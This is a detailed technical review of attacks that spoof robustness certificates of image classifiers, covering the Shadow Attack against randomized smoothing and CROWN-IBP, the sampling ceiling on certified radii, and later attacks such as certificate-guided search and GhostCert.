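The main attacks on randomized smoothing used 400 noisy copies and 300 steps of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random sample, in this case of the noise. The table compares these settings with those of the ablation study, which varied parts of the attack to test what each part did.

| Setting | Main attacks | Ablation study |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy copies | 400 | 50 |
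| Steps | 300 | 30 |
| Learning rate (step size) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| λ_tv, weight on total variation | 0.3 | 0.3, or varied from 0 to 0.30 |
| λ_c, weight on average change | 1.0 | 20 |
| λ_s, weight on channel differences | 0.5 (three-channel only) | varied from 0 to 5.0 |

At 400 copies per step, one search runs 120,000 images through the network, and the attacker must compute a gradient for each. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure uses somewhat fewer, at 100,100 noisy copies. Nine searches for a CIFAR-10 image require running more than a million images through the network. Spoofing a certificate this way is slow, but quite feasible for anyone with the computing resources to run the classifier.

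The weight on average change, λ_c, looks light in the main attacks, where it is 1.0. Suppose a perturbation raises the wrong label's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 on every noisy copy, which improves the loss by 0.18. If it also brightens the whole picture by 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 (about 25 levels), the added penalty is only 0.03, so the perturbation is still a net gain for the attack. With the ablation study's weight of 20, the same brightening adds a penalty of 0.6, which outweighs the gain.

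### What the ablation study found

Ghiasi and colleagues ran the ablation study on ten images, the first of each class in the CIFAR-10 validation set. They started each search from a randomly perturbed copy of the image and tracked the loss and the penalties over the first ten steps. They found that the attack converged in about 10 steps and that the images already looked natural after a few, but they kept 300 steps for the main attacks "to be safe". Ten small images are reasonable evidence that the attack converges quickly on CIFAR-10, but little evidence about ImageNet, where the search has 49 times as many values to adjust.

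Ghiasi and colleagues showed the visual effect of the weights by printing rows of attacked images with one weight rising from left to right. They raised λ_s from 0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.5, using the three-channel attack, and λ_tv from 0 to 0.30 in steps of 0.03. With λ_s at 0, this penalty does not limit how much the attack tints the image, and larger weights push the perturbation towards grey. With λ_tv at 0, the smoothness term does not penalise speckle more than shading, and larger weights favour smooth patterns. They also plotted the average channel difference and the total variation at each weight.

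The main attacks used the highest λ_tv in that range but a λ_s near the bottom of its range. So smoothness mattered a good deal in these attacks, while the three-channel version could still change colours somewhat.

Ghiasi and colleagues did not vary λ_c, and they set it much higher in the ablation study than in the main attacks, so the study's pictures only roughly show how the main attacks look. They also did not report how the spoofed radius changes as a penalty weight rises, which an attacker would want to know because a heavier penalty ought to make the image more natural and the certificate weaker. The ablation study compares radii only between the one-channel and three-channel attacks, which did almost equally well on 100 random CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5.

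Anyone who wants to fill these gaps can start from the code that Ghiasi and colleagues released, or from the version in the *art.attacks.evasion* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks and defences. The toolbox version's default settings match the main attacks, with 400 noisy copies, 300 steps and the same three weights. It works on ordinary and smoothed classifiers written in PyTorch or TensorFlow, and can aim at a chosen label. Because the attack needs so much memory, the module accepts only one image at a time.

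## How well did the attack work against randomized smoothing?

Ghiasi and colleagues ran the Shadow Attack against smoothed classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it almost always produced a wrong label with a certificate. On CIFAR-10, these certificates had a larger average radius than those for unaltered images. On ImageNet, the two averages were about equal at the lowest noise level, but the attack's was much smaller at the two higher levels.

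### Success rates

The experiments covered four noise levels on CIFAR-10 (σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1) and the highest three on ImageNet. Ghiasi and colleagues reported success rates only for validation images on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. The three-channel attack found an adversarial example for all of these images, and the one-channel attack, which can only add grey, found one for 98.5% of them.

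A classifier can mislabel an image without abstaining, and Ghiasi and colleagues did not state whether they also dropped images that it mislabelled before the attack. If they kept those images, some of the successes needed no attack. Vo and colleagues later avoided this problem by starting only from correctly classified images.

Even a success rate of 100% means little by itself, because the attack has no hard limit on the size of the perturbation. How impressive the rate is depends on how natural the attacked images look. Ghiasi and colleagues judged this by eye and did not report the lengths of their perturbations. They could have shown viewers a mixture of clean and attacked images and asked which were altered. Without such a test, nobody can tell how many of the successful attacks would have escaped notice. Vo and colleagues did run a user study of visibility for their own, later attack.

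### How strong were the certificates?

The success rates also don't show how strong the certificates were, since Ghiasi and colleagues set no minimum radius for a success. To measure strength, they compared average radii. The table gives the mean radii, with standard deviations in brackets, and the percentage difference between the two means.

| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images | Difference |
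|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 (0.056) | 0.22 (0.005) | +57% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.111) | 0.35 (0.062) | +17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 (0.234) | 0.65 (0.140) | +38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 (0.556) | 0.85 (0.442) | +9% |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 (0.109) | 0.31 (0.109) | +3% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 (0.217) | 0.38 (0.191) | −38% |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 (0.519) | 0.64 (0.322) | −38% |

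The CIFAR-10 results suggest that rejecting weak certificates is a poor way to catch attacks. Suppose a defender at σ = 0.5 accepts only labels whose certified radius is at least 0.47, the average for natural images. The attacked images' radii have a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so at least about 60% of those images must pass, whatever the exact distribution. The defender would also reject many clean images.

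The same rule would work much better on ImageNet, though it would still be a poor filter. At σ = 0.5 the natural average is 0.61, and at most about 41% of the attacked images could reach it, so the rule would no longer favour the attacker.

Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that their attacked images had larger radii on average than natural ones for the various base models and noise levels, but their table doesn't support this. In two of its seven rows, the natural images had a much larger mean radius. The claim is also false as an average over all the rows, because the seven natural means average 0.52 and the seven attacked means average 0.49.

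The one ImageNet row in the attack's favour is effectively a tie. According to Vo and colleagues, the ImageNet test used 50 images. If the natural and attacked radii are treated as independent samples of that size, the difference of 0.01 is about half its standard error. The two shortfalls are around five times their standard errors, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

A more likely explanation is the choice of target labels, since Ghiasi and colleagues tried every wrong label on CIFAR-10 but only ten on ImageNet. A wider search might well find stronger certificates, but the 2020 results don't show how much stronger. It's also possible that large photographs under heavy noise are harder to push deep into the region of a wrong label with a faint perturbation.

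Spoofing still works on ImageNet, in that a system that trusts every certified label would accept the wrong one. At σ = 0.5, a radius of 0.38 means the wrong label provably gets at least 78% of the vote. But the stronger claim that spoofed certificates typically look better than genuine ones fails on ImageNet. The paper's opening example, in which the radius rose from 0.13 to 0.24, can mislead on this point because the original photograph was unusually fragile. Its radius was less than half the lowest ImageNet average, and the spoofed radius was also below average.

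### The ceiling on any radius

In the table, the radii for attacked images at σ = 0.12 have a standard deviation of 0.005, less than a tenth of that for natural images. Nearly all the attacked images must have received almost the same radius, which is odd for an attack on many different pictures. The likely cause is that sampling puts a ceiling on the radius.

A smoothed classifier's radius depends on how many noisy copies the certifier draws, as well as on the image. Suppose all n copies get the same label. If the true probability of that label were p, a unanimous sample would turn up with probability pⁿ. The certifier may overstate p with a probability of at most α, so the highest lower bound it can report is the value at which pⁿ = α, which is α^(1/n). Putting this into the radius formula gives the largest radius that any image can receive:

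R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

Cohen and colleagues derived this ceiling to show how slowly the radius grows with more samples. With their usual α of 0.001, the ceiling is as follows.

| Noisy copies (n) | Highest provable share | Ceiling | Ceiling at σ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.18 |
| 200 | 96.6% | 1.83σ | 0.22 |
| 400 | 98.3% | 2.12σ | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ | 0.30 |
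| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 0.38 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ | 0.46 |

Ghiasi and colleagues put the maximum radius at 4σ, which is roughly what Cohen and colleagues' 100,000 copies allow. They did not state how many copies they used to certify their own images. The mean of 0.22, with almost no spread, matches what 200 copies would produce if nearly every attacked image got a unanimous vote. One differing vote out of 200 would lower the radius from 0.22 to about 0.20, so a standard deviation of 0.005 means there could have been very few such votes. With 100,000 copies, the same result would require the wrong label's share of the votes to be within a fraction of a percentage point of 96.7% on image after image, and the attack isn't designed to produce a particular share.

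The ImageNet figures for natural images also suggest a small sample of copies. At σ = 0.25, the radii have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.109, so no more than about 23% of them can reach 0.5. When Cohen and colleagues certified ImageNet photographs at this noise level with 100,000 copies, 49% had both the right label and a radius of at least 0.5. With 200 copies, the largest possible radius would be 0.46. The figure of 200 is inferred from published averages and assumes that α was 0.001, but those averages are hard to reconcile with 100,000 copies.

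Certificates computed from fewer copies hold with the same confidence but are more conservative. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) found in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* that cutting the number of copies by a factor of ten or a hundred commonly shrinks the radius by only about 20%. However, going from 100,000 copies to 200 is a cut by a factor of 500, which would shrink the radius by more than half for an image with a unanimous vote.

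### What a low ceiling does to the comparison

A low maximum certified radius hides differences between very stable images. Suppose one image keeps its label on 99.9% of noisy copies and another keeps it on all of them. With 200 copies, both will usually get a unanimous vote and the same radius of 1.83σ. With 100,000 copies, the first would get about 3.0σ and the second 3.8σ.

So the number of noisy copies sampled per image can change which of two groups has the larger average radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) gave an example in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, with two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier ignores its input and always gives the same label, so it is right on half the images, with unanimous votes. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. If a wrong label counts as a radius of 0, as is usual when comparing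 defences, the first classifier has the larger average with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544), the second with 100 (0.756 against 0.750), and the first again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

The same problem affects Ghiasi and colleagues' results, although they compared attacked images with natural ones rather than one defence with another. For the standard ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues list an average radius of 0.476 with 100,000 copies, again counting wrong labels as 0. Since the classifier was right on 66.7% of the images, the average among those it got right was about 0.71, more than twice the 0.30 that Ghiasi and colleagues reported for natural images. The larger sample would have raised the radii of the attacked images too, but we can't tell from their published mean of 0.31 whether they would have risen as much.

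At σ = 0.12 on CIFAR-10, the ceiling probably makes the attack look weaker than it is. If nearly every attacked image had a unanimous vote, then 0.22 is just the largest radius that 200 copies can certify, and more copies might have revealed much stronger spoofed certificates. At the higher noise levels, the attacked averages are well below the 200-copy ceiling, so the votes on many of those images must not have been unanimous. There the ceiling may instead have limited the radii of the most stable natural images. The CIFAR-10 averages are therefore decent evidence that spoofed certificates can match genuine ones when the certifier uses a small sample, but weaker evidence about a certifier that uses 100,000 copies.

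Averages can also hide what happened to individual images. Ghiasi and colleagues didn't report how often an attacked image got a larger radius than its original. A defender who sets a minimum radius would want to compare the share of attacked images that clear it with the share of clean images that do.

### An adversarially trained smoothed classifier

An obvious defense against the attack is to train a better classifier. SmoothAdv, then the strongest version of randomized smoothing, adds training on adversarial examples designed to fool the smoothed classifier. This made the certificates for ordinary images considerably larger.

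Ghiasi and colleagues attacked the released SmoothAdv model for CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. They used only 40% of the validation images from their main test because they lacked computing power. The natural images had a mean radius of 0.60 (standard deviation 0.34), and the attacked images had a mean of 0.65 (0.16).

The attacked mean is 0.65, the same as for the ordinary smoothed classifier, but the natural mean rose from 0.47 to 0.60. Adversarial training therefore narrowed the gap from 0.18 to 0.05 by strengthening the genuine certificates, not by weakening the spoofed ones. The exact match at 0.65 may be partly luck, since the two tests used different numbers of images. The remaining gap is small compared with the spread of either group, so the safest conclusion is that spoofed certificates on SmoothAdv were about as strong as genuine ones.

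Ghiasi and colleagues remarked that many of the natural images had the maximum radius, which is further evidence for a low ceiling. With 100,000 copies, the maximum at σ = 0.5 would be 1.91, and given a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.34, no more than about 6% of the images could have reached it. With 200 copies, the maximum would be 0.91, and many more could have reached it. If the ceiling was that low, the natural mean of 0.60 understates how stable SmoothAdv is on clean images, and a larger sample might have given the natural images the higher mean.

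They suggested that the larger natural radii may come from "excessive invariance", meaning that adversarial training had made the network ignore changes that should affect its prediction. That would help explain why better training didn't shrink the spoofed certificates, since a network that ignores too much can be as stable on a wrong label as on a right one. They did not test the idea, and results from one model at one noise level could hardly settle it.

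## How was the attack carried over to bound-propagation defences?

Bound propagation uses ordinary arithmetic to calculate a limit on how far a network's output can move when an attacker changes the input by up to ε. It doesn't rely on a vote among noisy copies of the input, as randomized smoothing does. Ghiasi and colleagues adapted their attack to CROWN-IBP, then a leading defence of this kind, and obtained certificates for wrong labels on between a third and a half of the CIFAR-10 images they attacked.

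### Interval bound propagation, step by step

The simplest version of the defence is interval bound propagation (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, showed that it could train larger provably robust networks than more elaborate methods could. It begins by replacing each pixel value with an interval that runs from ε below the value to ε above it, which covers every ℓ∞ change of up to ε. It then pushes the intervals through the network:

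1. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants. IBP describes each interval by its centre μ and half-width r. The new centres are Wμ plus the constants, and the new half-widths are |W|r, where |W| is the weights without their minus signs.
2. An activation function follows, usually ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU never decreases, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval. For example, [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].
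3. These two steps repeat until the last layer, which gives each label a score.
4. For every other label, IBP computes the lowest possible margin, which is the predicted label's score minus the other label's. If all these margins are above zero, no allowed change can alter the label, and the classifier issues a certificate.

The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

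Suppose a classifier has two inputs, a and b, and two labels, "panda" and "gibbon", and panda's margin over gibbon is 2a − b. If each input can change by up to ε = 0.1, the margin can change by up to 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is the half-width of its interval. At the input (0.5, 0.2) the margin is 0.8, so its interval is [0.5, 1.1] and the classifier certifies "panda". At (0.1, 0.7) the margin is −0.5, so its interval is [−0.8, −0.2] and the classifier certifies "gibbon".

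Both proofs are correct. If an attacker starts with the first input, a real panda, and changes it into the second, the defender receives a valid proof for "gibbon".

Inputs with certificates for different labels must be at least 2ε apart, since their certified regions cannot overlap. Here 2ε is 0.2, and the two inputs are 0.5 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. If an image has a correct certificate at ε = 8/255, an attacker must therefore change at least one colour value by at least 16 brightness levels to get a spoofed certificate at the same ε. At ε = 2/255, the minimum is 4 levels.

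### What CROWN-IBP adds

IBP is quick, but its intervals are often too wide because it ignores that different values in the network depend on the same pixels. Suppose another network computes u = a + b and v = a − b, and its margin is u − v. At (0.5, 0.2), with ε = 0.1 again, u lies in [0.5, 0.9] and v in [0.1, 0.5], so IBP puts the margin in [0, 0.8] and narrowly fails to issue a certificate. But u − v always equals 2b, so the margin lies in [0.2, 0.6] and the label cannot change. For the margin to reach 0, a would have to be 0.4 in u and 0.6 in v at the same time.

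*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combined IBP with a tighter method called CROWN. The combined method, CROWN-IBP, first runs the intervals forward through the network. It then works backwards, rewriting the margin in terms of earlier and earlier layers until only the input pixels remain. In the example, the backward pass turns u − v into (a + b) − (a − b), the a's cancel, and the network gets its certificate.

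ReLU complicates the rewriting because it isn't a straight line. If a value's interval is entirely positive or entirely negative, ReLU is a straight line over it. If the interval includes both signs, CROWN bounds ReLU above and below with straight lines. For a value z in [−1, 3], the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75 and the lower line is z itself. The backward pass uses whichever line makes the margin smaller, so the final bound can be below the true minimum margin, but never above it.

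The original CROWN also runs a backward pass for each hidden layer, which is very slow. CROWN-IBP uses the forward intervals for the hidden layers and runs a backward pass only for the final margins. Zhang and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP training took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training with IBP alone. Wong and Kolter's polytope method, even with a later speed-up, took more than 150 times as long as IBP on one of the networks.

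CROWN-IBP certificates involve no sampling, so the same image always gets the same bound. Cullen and colleagues call such methods "exact", in contrast to high-probability ones, but an exact bound can still be loose, as the example with u and v shows.

With bound-propagation defences, the user chooses ε, and the classifier either certifies the label at that distance or doesn't. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore counted certificates in this experiment instead of comparing average radii.

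### How training rewards tight bounds

Bound propagation usually certifies very little on an ordinary network, because the intervals widen from layer to layer. Gowal and colleagues got round this by training the network to suit the bounds. For each training image, they construct a worst-case set of scores in which the true label gets its lowest possible score and every other label its highest. The training loss is

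κ × (cross-entropy on the actual scores) + (1 − κ) × (cross-entropy on the worst-case scores).

The first term is lower when the network predicts the correct label, and the second is lower when the bounds can also prove that label. Training can therefore reduce the second term either by widening the margin or by narrowing the intervals. In the panda example, the first input has an actual margin of 0.8 and a worst-case margin of 0.5, which give losses of 0.37 and 0.47.

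Starting with the full worst-case loss makes training unstable, so Gowal and colleagues phase it in. They begin with κ = 1 and ε = 0, then lower κ to one half and raise ε to its target. Zhang and colleagues also use the tighter CROWN-style bounds early in training, when plain interval bounds are loosest. For their main results at 8/255, they shift to plain IBP by the end of training, but at 2/255 they keep the tighter bounds throughout.

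The network adapts well to IBP. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with a slow solver that can search exhaustively for a label change. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP failed to prove the correct label for 68.44% of test images, and the solver failed for 67.96%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where IBP failed for 55.88% and the solver for 49.98%.

Training can also fit a network to one kind of bound and not to another. Zhang and colleagues took an IBP-trained network with a failure rate of 73.34% under IBP at 8/255 and checked it with CROWN, normally the tighter method. The failure rate rose to 82.68%. A missing certificate may therefore only mean that the network was not trained to suit the bound used to check it.

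### Aiming the training loss at a wrong label

This training method adjusts the network's weights to lower the worst-case loss for the true label. Ghiasi and colleagues reuse that loss in their attack. They keep the weights fixed and change the image to lower the loss for a wrong label, while their three penalties keep the change smooth and faint.

A worst-case loss below 0.69 guarantees a certificate for any number of labels, because every worst-case margin is then positive. In the panda example, moving from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.7) cuts the worst-case loss for "gibbon" from 1.39 to 0.60.

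Ordinary cross-entropy guides the attack less well than the worst-case loss. At (0.2, 0.5) the margin is −0.1, so the classifier outputs "gibbon", and the ordinary loss for that label has fallen to 0.64. But the margin's interval, [−0.4, 0.2], includes zero, so there is no certificate. The worst-case loss is 0.80, which correctly shows that the attack must continue. Getting a wrong label requires an ℓ∞ move of just over 0.27 from the original panda, and getting a certificate for it requires a move of just over 0.37, which is exactly ε farther.

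Ghiasi and colleagues also tried the Shadow Attack with ordinary cross-entropy, and its error rates (the share of attacks that failed to get a certified wrong label) were on average roughly 50% larger than with the training loss. This must be a relative increase, since adding 50 percentage points to the training-loss average of 59% would exceed 100%. On that reading, the cross-entropy version got certified wrong labels for only about 11% of images, compared with 41% for the training-loss version. Causing a misclassification is much easier than getting the wrong label certified, and most of the attack's success came from targeting the certificate directly.

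The researchers used only the one-channel version of the attack here, to save time. The penalty C became the perturbation's ℓ2 length, with a weight of 0.02, and the learning rate rose from 0.1 to 200. The weight on total variation fell from 0.3 to 0.000009, about 33,000 times smaller. The loss is also different, so the smaller weight doesn't prove that the perturbations were rougher. The paper's example images appear to come from the attacks on smoothed classifiers, so it is even less certain how natural the attacked images looked here.

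### Robust error and attack error

The results use two error rates, each defined from the point of view of the side that wants it low:

- Robust error is the share of natural images that the classifier either labels wrongly or labels correctly without a certificate. The defender wants this to be low.
- Attack error is the share of attacked images that the classifier either labels correctly or labels wrongly without a certificate. The attacker wants this to be low.

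Ghiasi and colleagues attacked four groups of CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues had released, and took the robust errors from the CROWN-IBP paper. The table gives the mean of each error rate, with the lowest and highest in brackets. The last two columns show 100% minus these means, which is the share of natural images certified with the right label and the share of attacked images certified with a wrong one.

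| ε | Networks | Robust error, % | Attack error, % | Right certificates, natural images | Wrong certificates, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 57.55 (52.46–60.67) | 53.89 (45.90–65.74) | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 53.90 (52.52–56.05) | 49.77 (46.21–51.79) | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 72.15 (71.28–73.66) | 66.94 (63.43–71.02) | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 71.17 (70.79–72.29) | 67.32 (64.04–71.16) | 29% | 33% |

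In all four groups, the mean attack error is about four or five percentage points below the mean robust error, so the networks certified wrong labels on attacked images more often than right labels on natural ones.

Wrong certificates were more common than right ones on all nine small networks at 8/255, since the highest attack error (71.02%) was below the lowest robust error (71.28%). The same is true of the eight large networks at 2/255. But right certificates were more common on at least one of the small networks at 2/255, which had an attack error of 65.74%, while no network in that group had a robust error above 60.67%.

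One column heading is probably wrong. The three robust errors for small networks at 8/255 also appear in a table by Zhang and colleagues, where the middle figure, 72.15%, is the median of the nine networks, not the mean. The difference probably matters little, because the nine networks' errors span less than three percentage points.

### How much of this did the attack achieve?

The comparison between right and wrong certificates makes the attack look more effective than it was, because the classifiers were already inaccurate on clean images. According to Zhang and colleagues, the small network with the median robust error at 8/255 mislabelled 60.8% of clean test images. As with randomized smoothing, some of the successes may have needed no attack, since the definition of attack error doesn't exclude clean images that already had a wrong certificate.

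Ghiasi and colleagues did not report how many such images there were, and the number could be large. If the median network certified half the clean images it mislabelled, wrong certificates would cover 30% of clean images, close to the 33% that the attack achieved. The true share could be much lower, because images that a network mislabels often lie near a decision boundary.

The attack also failed on about two-thirds of images at 8/255, but it almost never failed against randomized smoothing. This doesn't establish that bound propagation is harder to spoof, because the smoothing experiments counted a wrong label with any certified radius as a success, while the bound-propagation experiments required the certificate to reach a fixed ε.

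The paper's text and table also disagree at ε = 2/255. The text puts the share of attacked images that certify at roughly 15%, and explains this as an attack error below 85%. The table implies shares of 46% for the small networks and 50% for the large ones. An attack error of 54% is below 85%, but the corresponding 46% share is far from 15%. The text also singles out 8/255 as the setting where attacked images certify more often than natural ones, whereas in the table this happens at both settings.

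The table is probably more reliable, because it gives separate figures for each group and the 15% may be left over from an earlier version of the experiment. Still, the 2/255 results deserve less trust than those at 8/255, where the text and the table agree.

The networks at 2/255 may also have been an early release. The revised CROWN-IBP paper, which uses the tighter backward bounds at this ε, gives the nine small networks a median robust error of 54.68%, compared with 57.55% in the table above. The revised figure is less than a percentage point above the mean attack error of 53.89%. But tighter bounds would probably certify more of the attacked images too, so the smaller gap does not mean that the attacker's lead disappears.

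### Certified training since 2020

Certified networks have improved since then, mostly at small ε. The strongest CROWN-IBP networks, which were larger than any in the attack, are a useful baseline. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports some of the best recent results. Certified accuracy here is the share of clean test images with a certificate for the right label.

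| CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Clean accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 | Clean accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2019) | 54.0% | 71.5% | 33.1% | 46.0% |
| Melis and colleagues (2026) | 65.1% | 79.2% | 35.8% | 53.7% |

Most leading methods now mix IBP with adversarial training. Melis and colleagues train a "teacher" network on adversarial examples, without certificates. They then train a second network to match the teacher's predictions while an IBP term keeps its bounds tight. Their results lead among ReLU networks, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) applies the phrase "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at 8/255 to methods that limit how fast a network's scores can change.

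Seven years of work added 11 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 but less than 3 at 8/255. Similarly, when Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tuned old and new methods in the same way for *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), they found that recent advances were much smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at larger ε. Some of the gain at 2/255 may also come from better verification. Researchers now usually certify the finished network with a slow, exhaustive verifier, whereas the CROWN-IBP figures come from the bounds alone. For the network that Gowal and colleagues tested at 2/255, switching to a slow solver added about 6 points without any change to the training.

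It's unclear how well the attack would work on these newer networks. Vo and colleagues reran the Shadow Attack, but all three defences they attacked use randomized smoothing. Higher clean accuracy should leave the attacker fewer images that the network already misclassifies.

The attack loss might also need changing. SABR, one of the leading methods that Kaulen and colleagues compared, trains with intervals around only a small part of the region that the final certificate covers, so the verifier has to prove the rest. An attacker could still aim the training loss at a wrong label, but a low loss would no longer guarantee a certificate. The attacker would have to run the verifier on each attacked image to check whether the spoof had worked.

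## Does spoofing a certificate need a large perturbation?

Ghiasi and colleagues wrote that certificate spoofing "requires large perturbations", and it does require a length of at least r + R, where r is the clean image's certified radius and R is the spoofed one. But the two Shadow Attack perturbations that Vo and colleagues displayed were seven to nine times as long as that minimum. Other attacks have come much closer to it, although the closest produced only weak certificates.

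### Two tests from 2022

An attacker who sees only the label a classifier returns needs a very long perturbation. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) ran three attacks of this kind on 200 ImageNet photographs, with up to 2,000 queries per photograph. The perturbations were at least 30 times as long as the certified radii.

When Maho and colleagues required 80% of the noisy copies to have wrong labels, the perturbations were only slightly larger than those needed to change the label. If all those copies shared one wrong label, the vote would support a radius of about 0.84σ, but the test did not require them to share one.

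*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) describes a test with an attacker who knows the model's weights. The researchers perturbed ImageNet photographs using PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, then certified them. For a standard smoothed classifier at σ = 1, the share of photographs with the right label and a radius of at least 0.5 fell from 38% to 24%. They did not report how many of the other photographs had a certificate for a wrong label and how many had none. The perturbations may also have been large in ℓ2 norm, since this limit allows a length of up to 24 on a 224-by-224 photograph.

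### Using certificates to shorten an attack

In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen and colleagues used certificates to find shorter perturbations. They looked for the shortest "confident" attack, one that changes the label and still gets a certificate with a radius above zero. Against a smoothed classifier, such an attack must make the wrong label's share of the vote exceed the runner-up's by more than the sampling error.

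That is a low bar. Cullen and colleagues used a version of the radius formula that takes the runner-up into account:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower bound on the top label's probability and p₂ is an upper bound on the runner-up's. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the bounds are 40% for a wrong label and 30% for the runner-up. The radius is then 0.07, so the attack counts as a success. Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure would abstain on the same image, because no label provably has more than half the vote.

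The attack has two stages:

1. The attacker starts at the clean image, computes its certificate, and steps in the direction that closes the gap between the top two labels fastest. Every image inside the certified ball has the original label, so the attacker makes the step long enough to leave the ball. Later steps also skip any ground that earlier certificates cover.
2. Once the label changes, the attacker turns back towards the clean image. Each new image has a certificate for the wrong label, and any step that stays inside that certified ball must keep the wrong label. The attacker can therefore shorten the perturbation without losing the misclassification.

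The first stage needs a gradient. A vote count doesn't provide a useful one because a tiny change to the image usually changes no votes, so Cullen and colleagues replaced the vote with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-Softmax. The attacker also needs the noise level σ to compute certificates, but an estimate is enough. In some of their tests, the attack still found shorter perturbations when the estimate was 50% too high.

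The second stage shortens the perturbation, but it also weakens the certificate. On the line from earlier, "panda" ends at position 1 and "gibbon" runs from 1 to 3. Suppose the certifier can prove only half the true distance to a boundary. The clean panda is at 0, and the attacker has reached 2, where the label is "gibbon" with a certified radius of 0.5. If the attacker moves back by 95% of the current radius each time, the next three positions are about 1.53, 1.28 and 1.14. After these three moves, the perturbation has shrunk from 2 to 1.14 and the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.07.

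*A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models* (2023) had already used radii from randomized smoothing to design attacks on networks that label each part of an image. In their later position paper, Cullen and colleagues explained that certificates, unlike gradients alone, show an attacker where adversarial examples cannot exist.

### How close the shortest attacks came

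The table gives the results at σ = 0.5 for this attack and for PGD, which Cullen and colleagues also ran against the smoothed classifier. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The last column shows how far the typical perturbation exceeded the clean image's certified radius r. For a confident attack, the theoretical minimum perturbation is only just above r, so a perfect result would be close to 0%.

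| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 length | Median excess over r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Certificate-guided | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
| MNIST | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate-guided | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| ImageNet | Certificate-guided | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |

These changes are small. On a CIFAR-10 image, a length of 0.83 comes to about four brightness levels per colour value if the attacker spreads it evenly. On a 224-by-224 photograph, a length of 1.14 lets the attacker change just over half the colour values by one level each.

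PGD did nearly as well on CIFAR-10, so an attacker doesn't need certificates to find a short perturbation there. The gap on ImageNet is larger, but the medians cover only successful attacks, and the certificate-guided attack failed on more photographs. If those were mainly the hard ones, its median would be misleadingly low. But it found the shortest perturbation 84% of the time in an image-by-image comparison, so its advantage is probably real. Cullen and colleagues suspected that a wider range of settings would raise the success rate on ImageNet.

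None of these results shows that a short perturbation can get a strong certificate. Cullen and colleagues did not report the spoofed radii, but the r + R bound means that a spoofed radius cannot exceed the perturbation's length minus r. For at least half the CIFAR-10 images that the attack fooled, the wrong label's radius was therefore at most 56% of the right label's. The wrong label's radius was probably much smaller than that, since the second stage keeps moving the image towards the boundary.

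How close the attack gets to the minimum also depends on the classifier. Cullen and colleagues tested a larger CIFAR-10 network trained with MACER, a method for enlarging certificates. At σ = 0.5 the attack succeeded on 77% of images, and the median perturbation length was 1.09, not much longer than before. But the median excess over r was 2,875%, so a typical perturbation was about 30 times the clean radius. They attributed this to certificates about ten times smaller than those in their main experiments, which is odd given MACER's purpose.

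They also attacked a small MNIST network certified with interval bound propagation and again reported that the shadow attack did better than PGD. They had not fully tuned either attack for that network, so the result mainly shows that the shadow attack can work on certificates that don't come from randomized smoothing.

### GhostCert

Vo and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, asked whether a fairly short perturbation could spoof a strong certificate. Their attack, GhostCert, assumes an attacker with full access to the network and the noise level. It changes only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier:

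1. The Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects, divides the photograph into regions. The attacker keeps those larger than 300 pixels and treats all the uncovered pixels as one more region.
2. A saliency map gives each pixel a value from 0 to 1 for its importance to the classifier's decision.
3. The attacker scores each region and keeps the best five.
4. PGD searches for a perturbation inside those regions, using many noisy copies of the photograph and a fixed ℓ2 budget.

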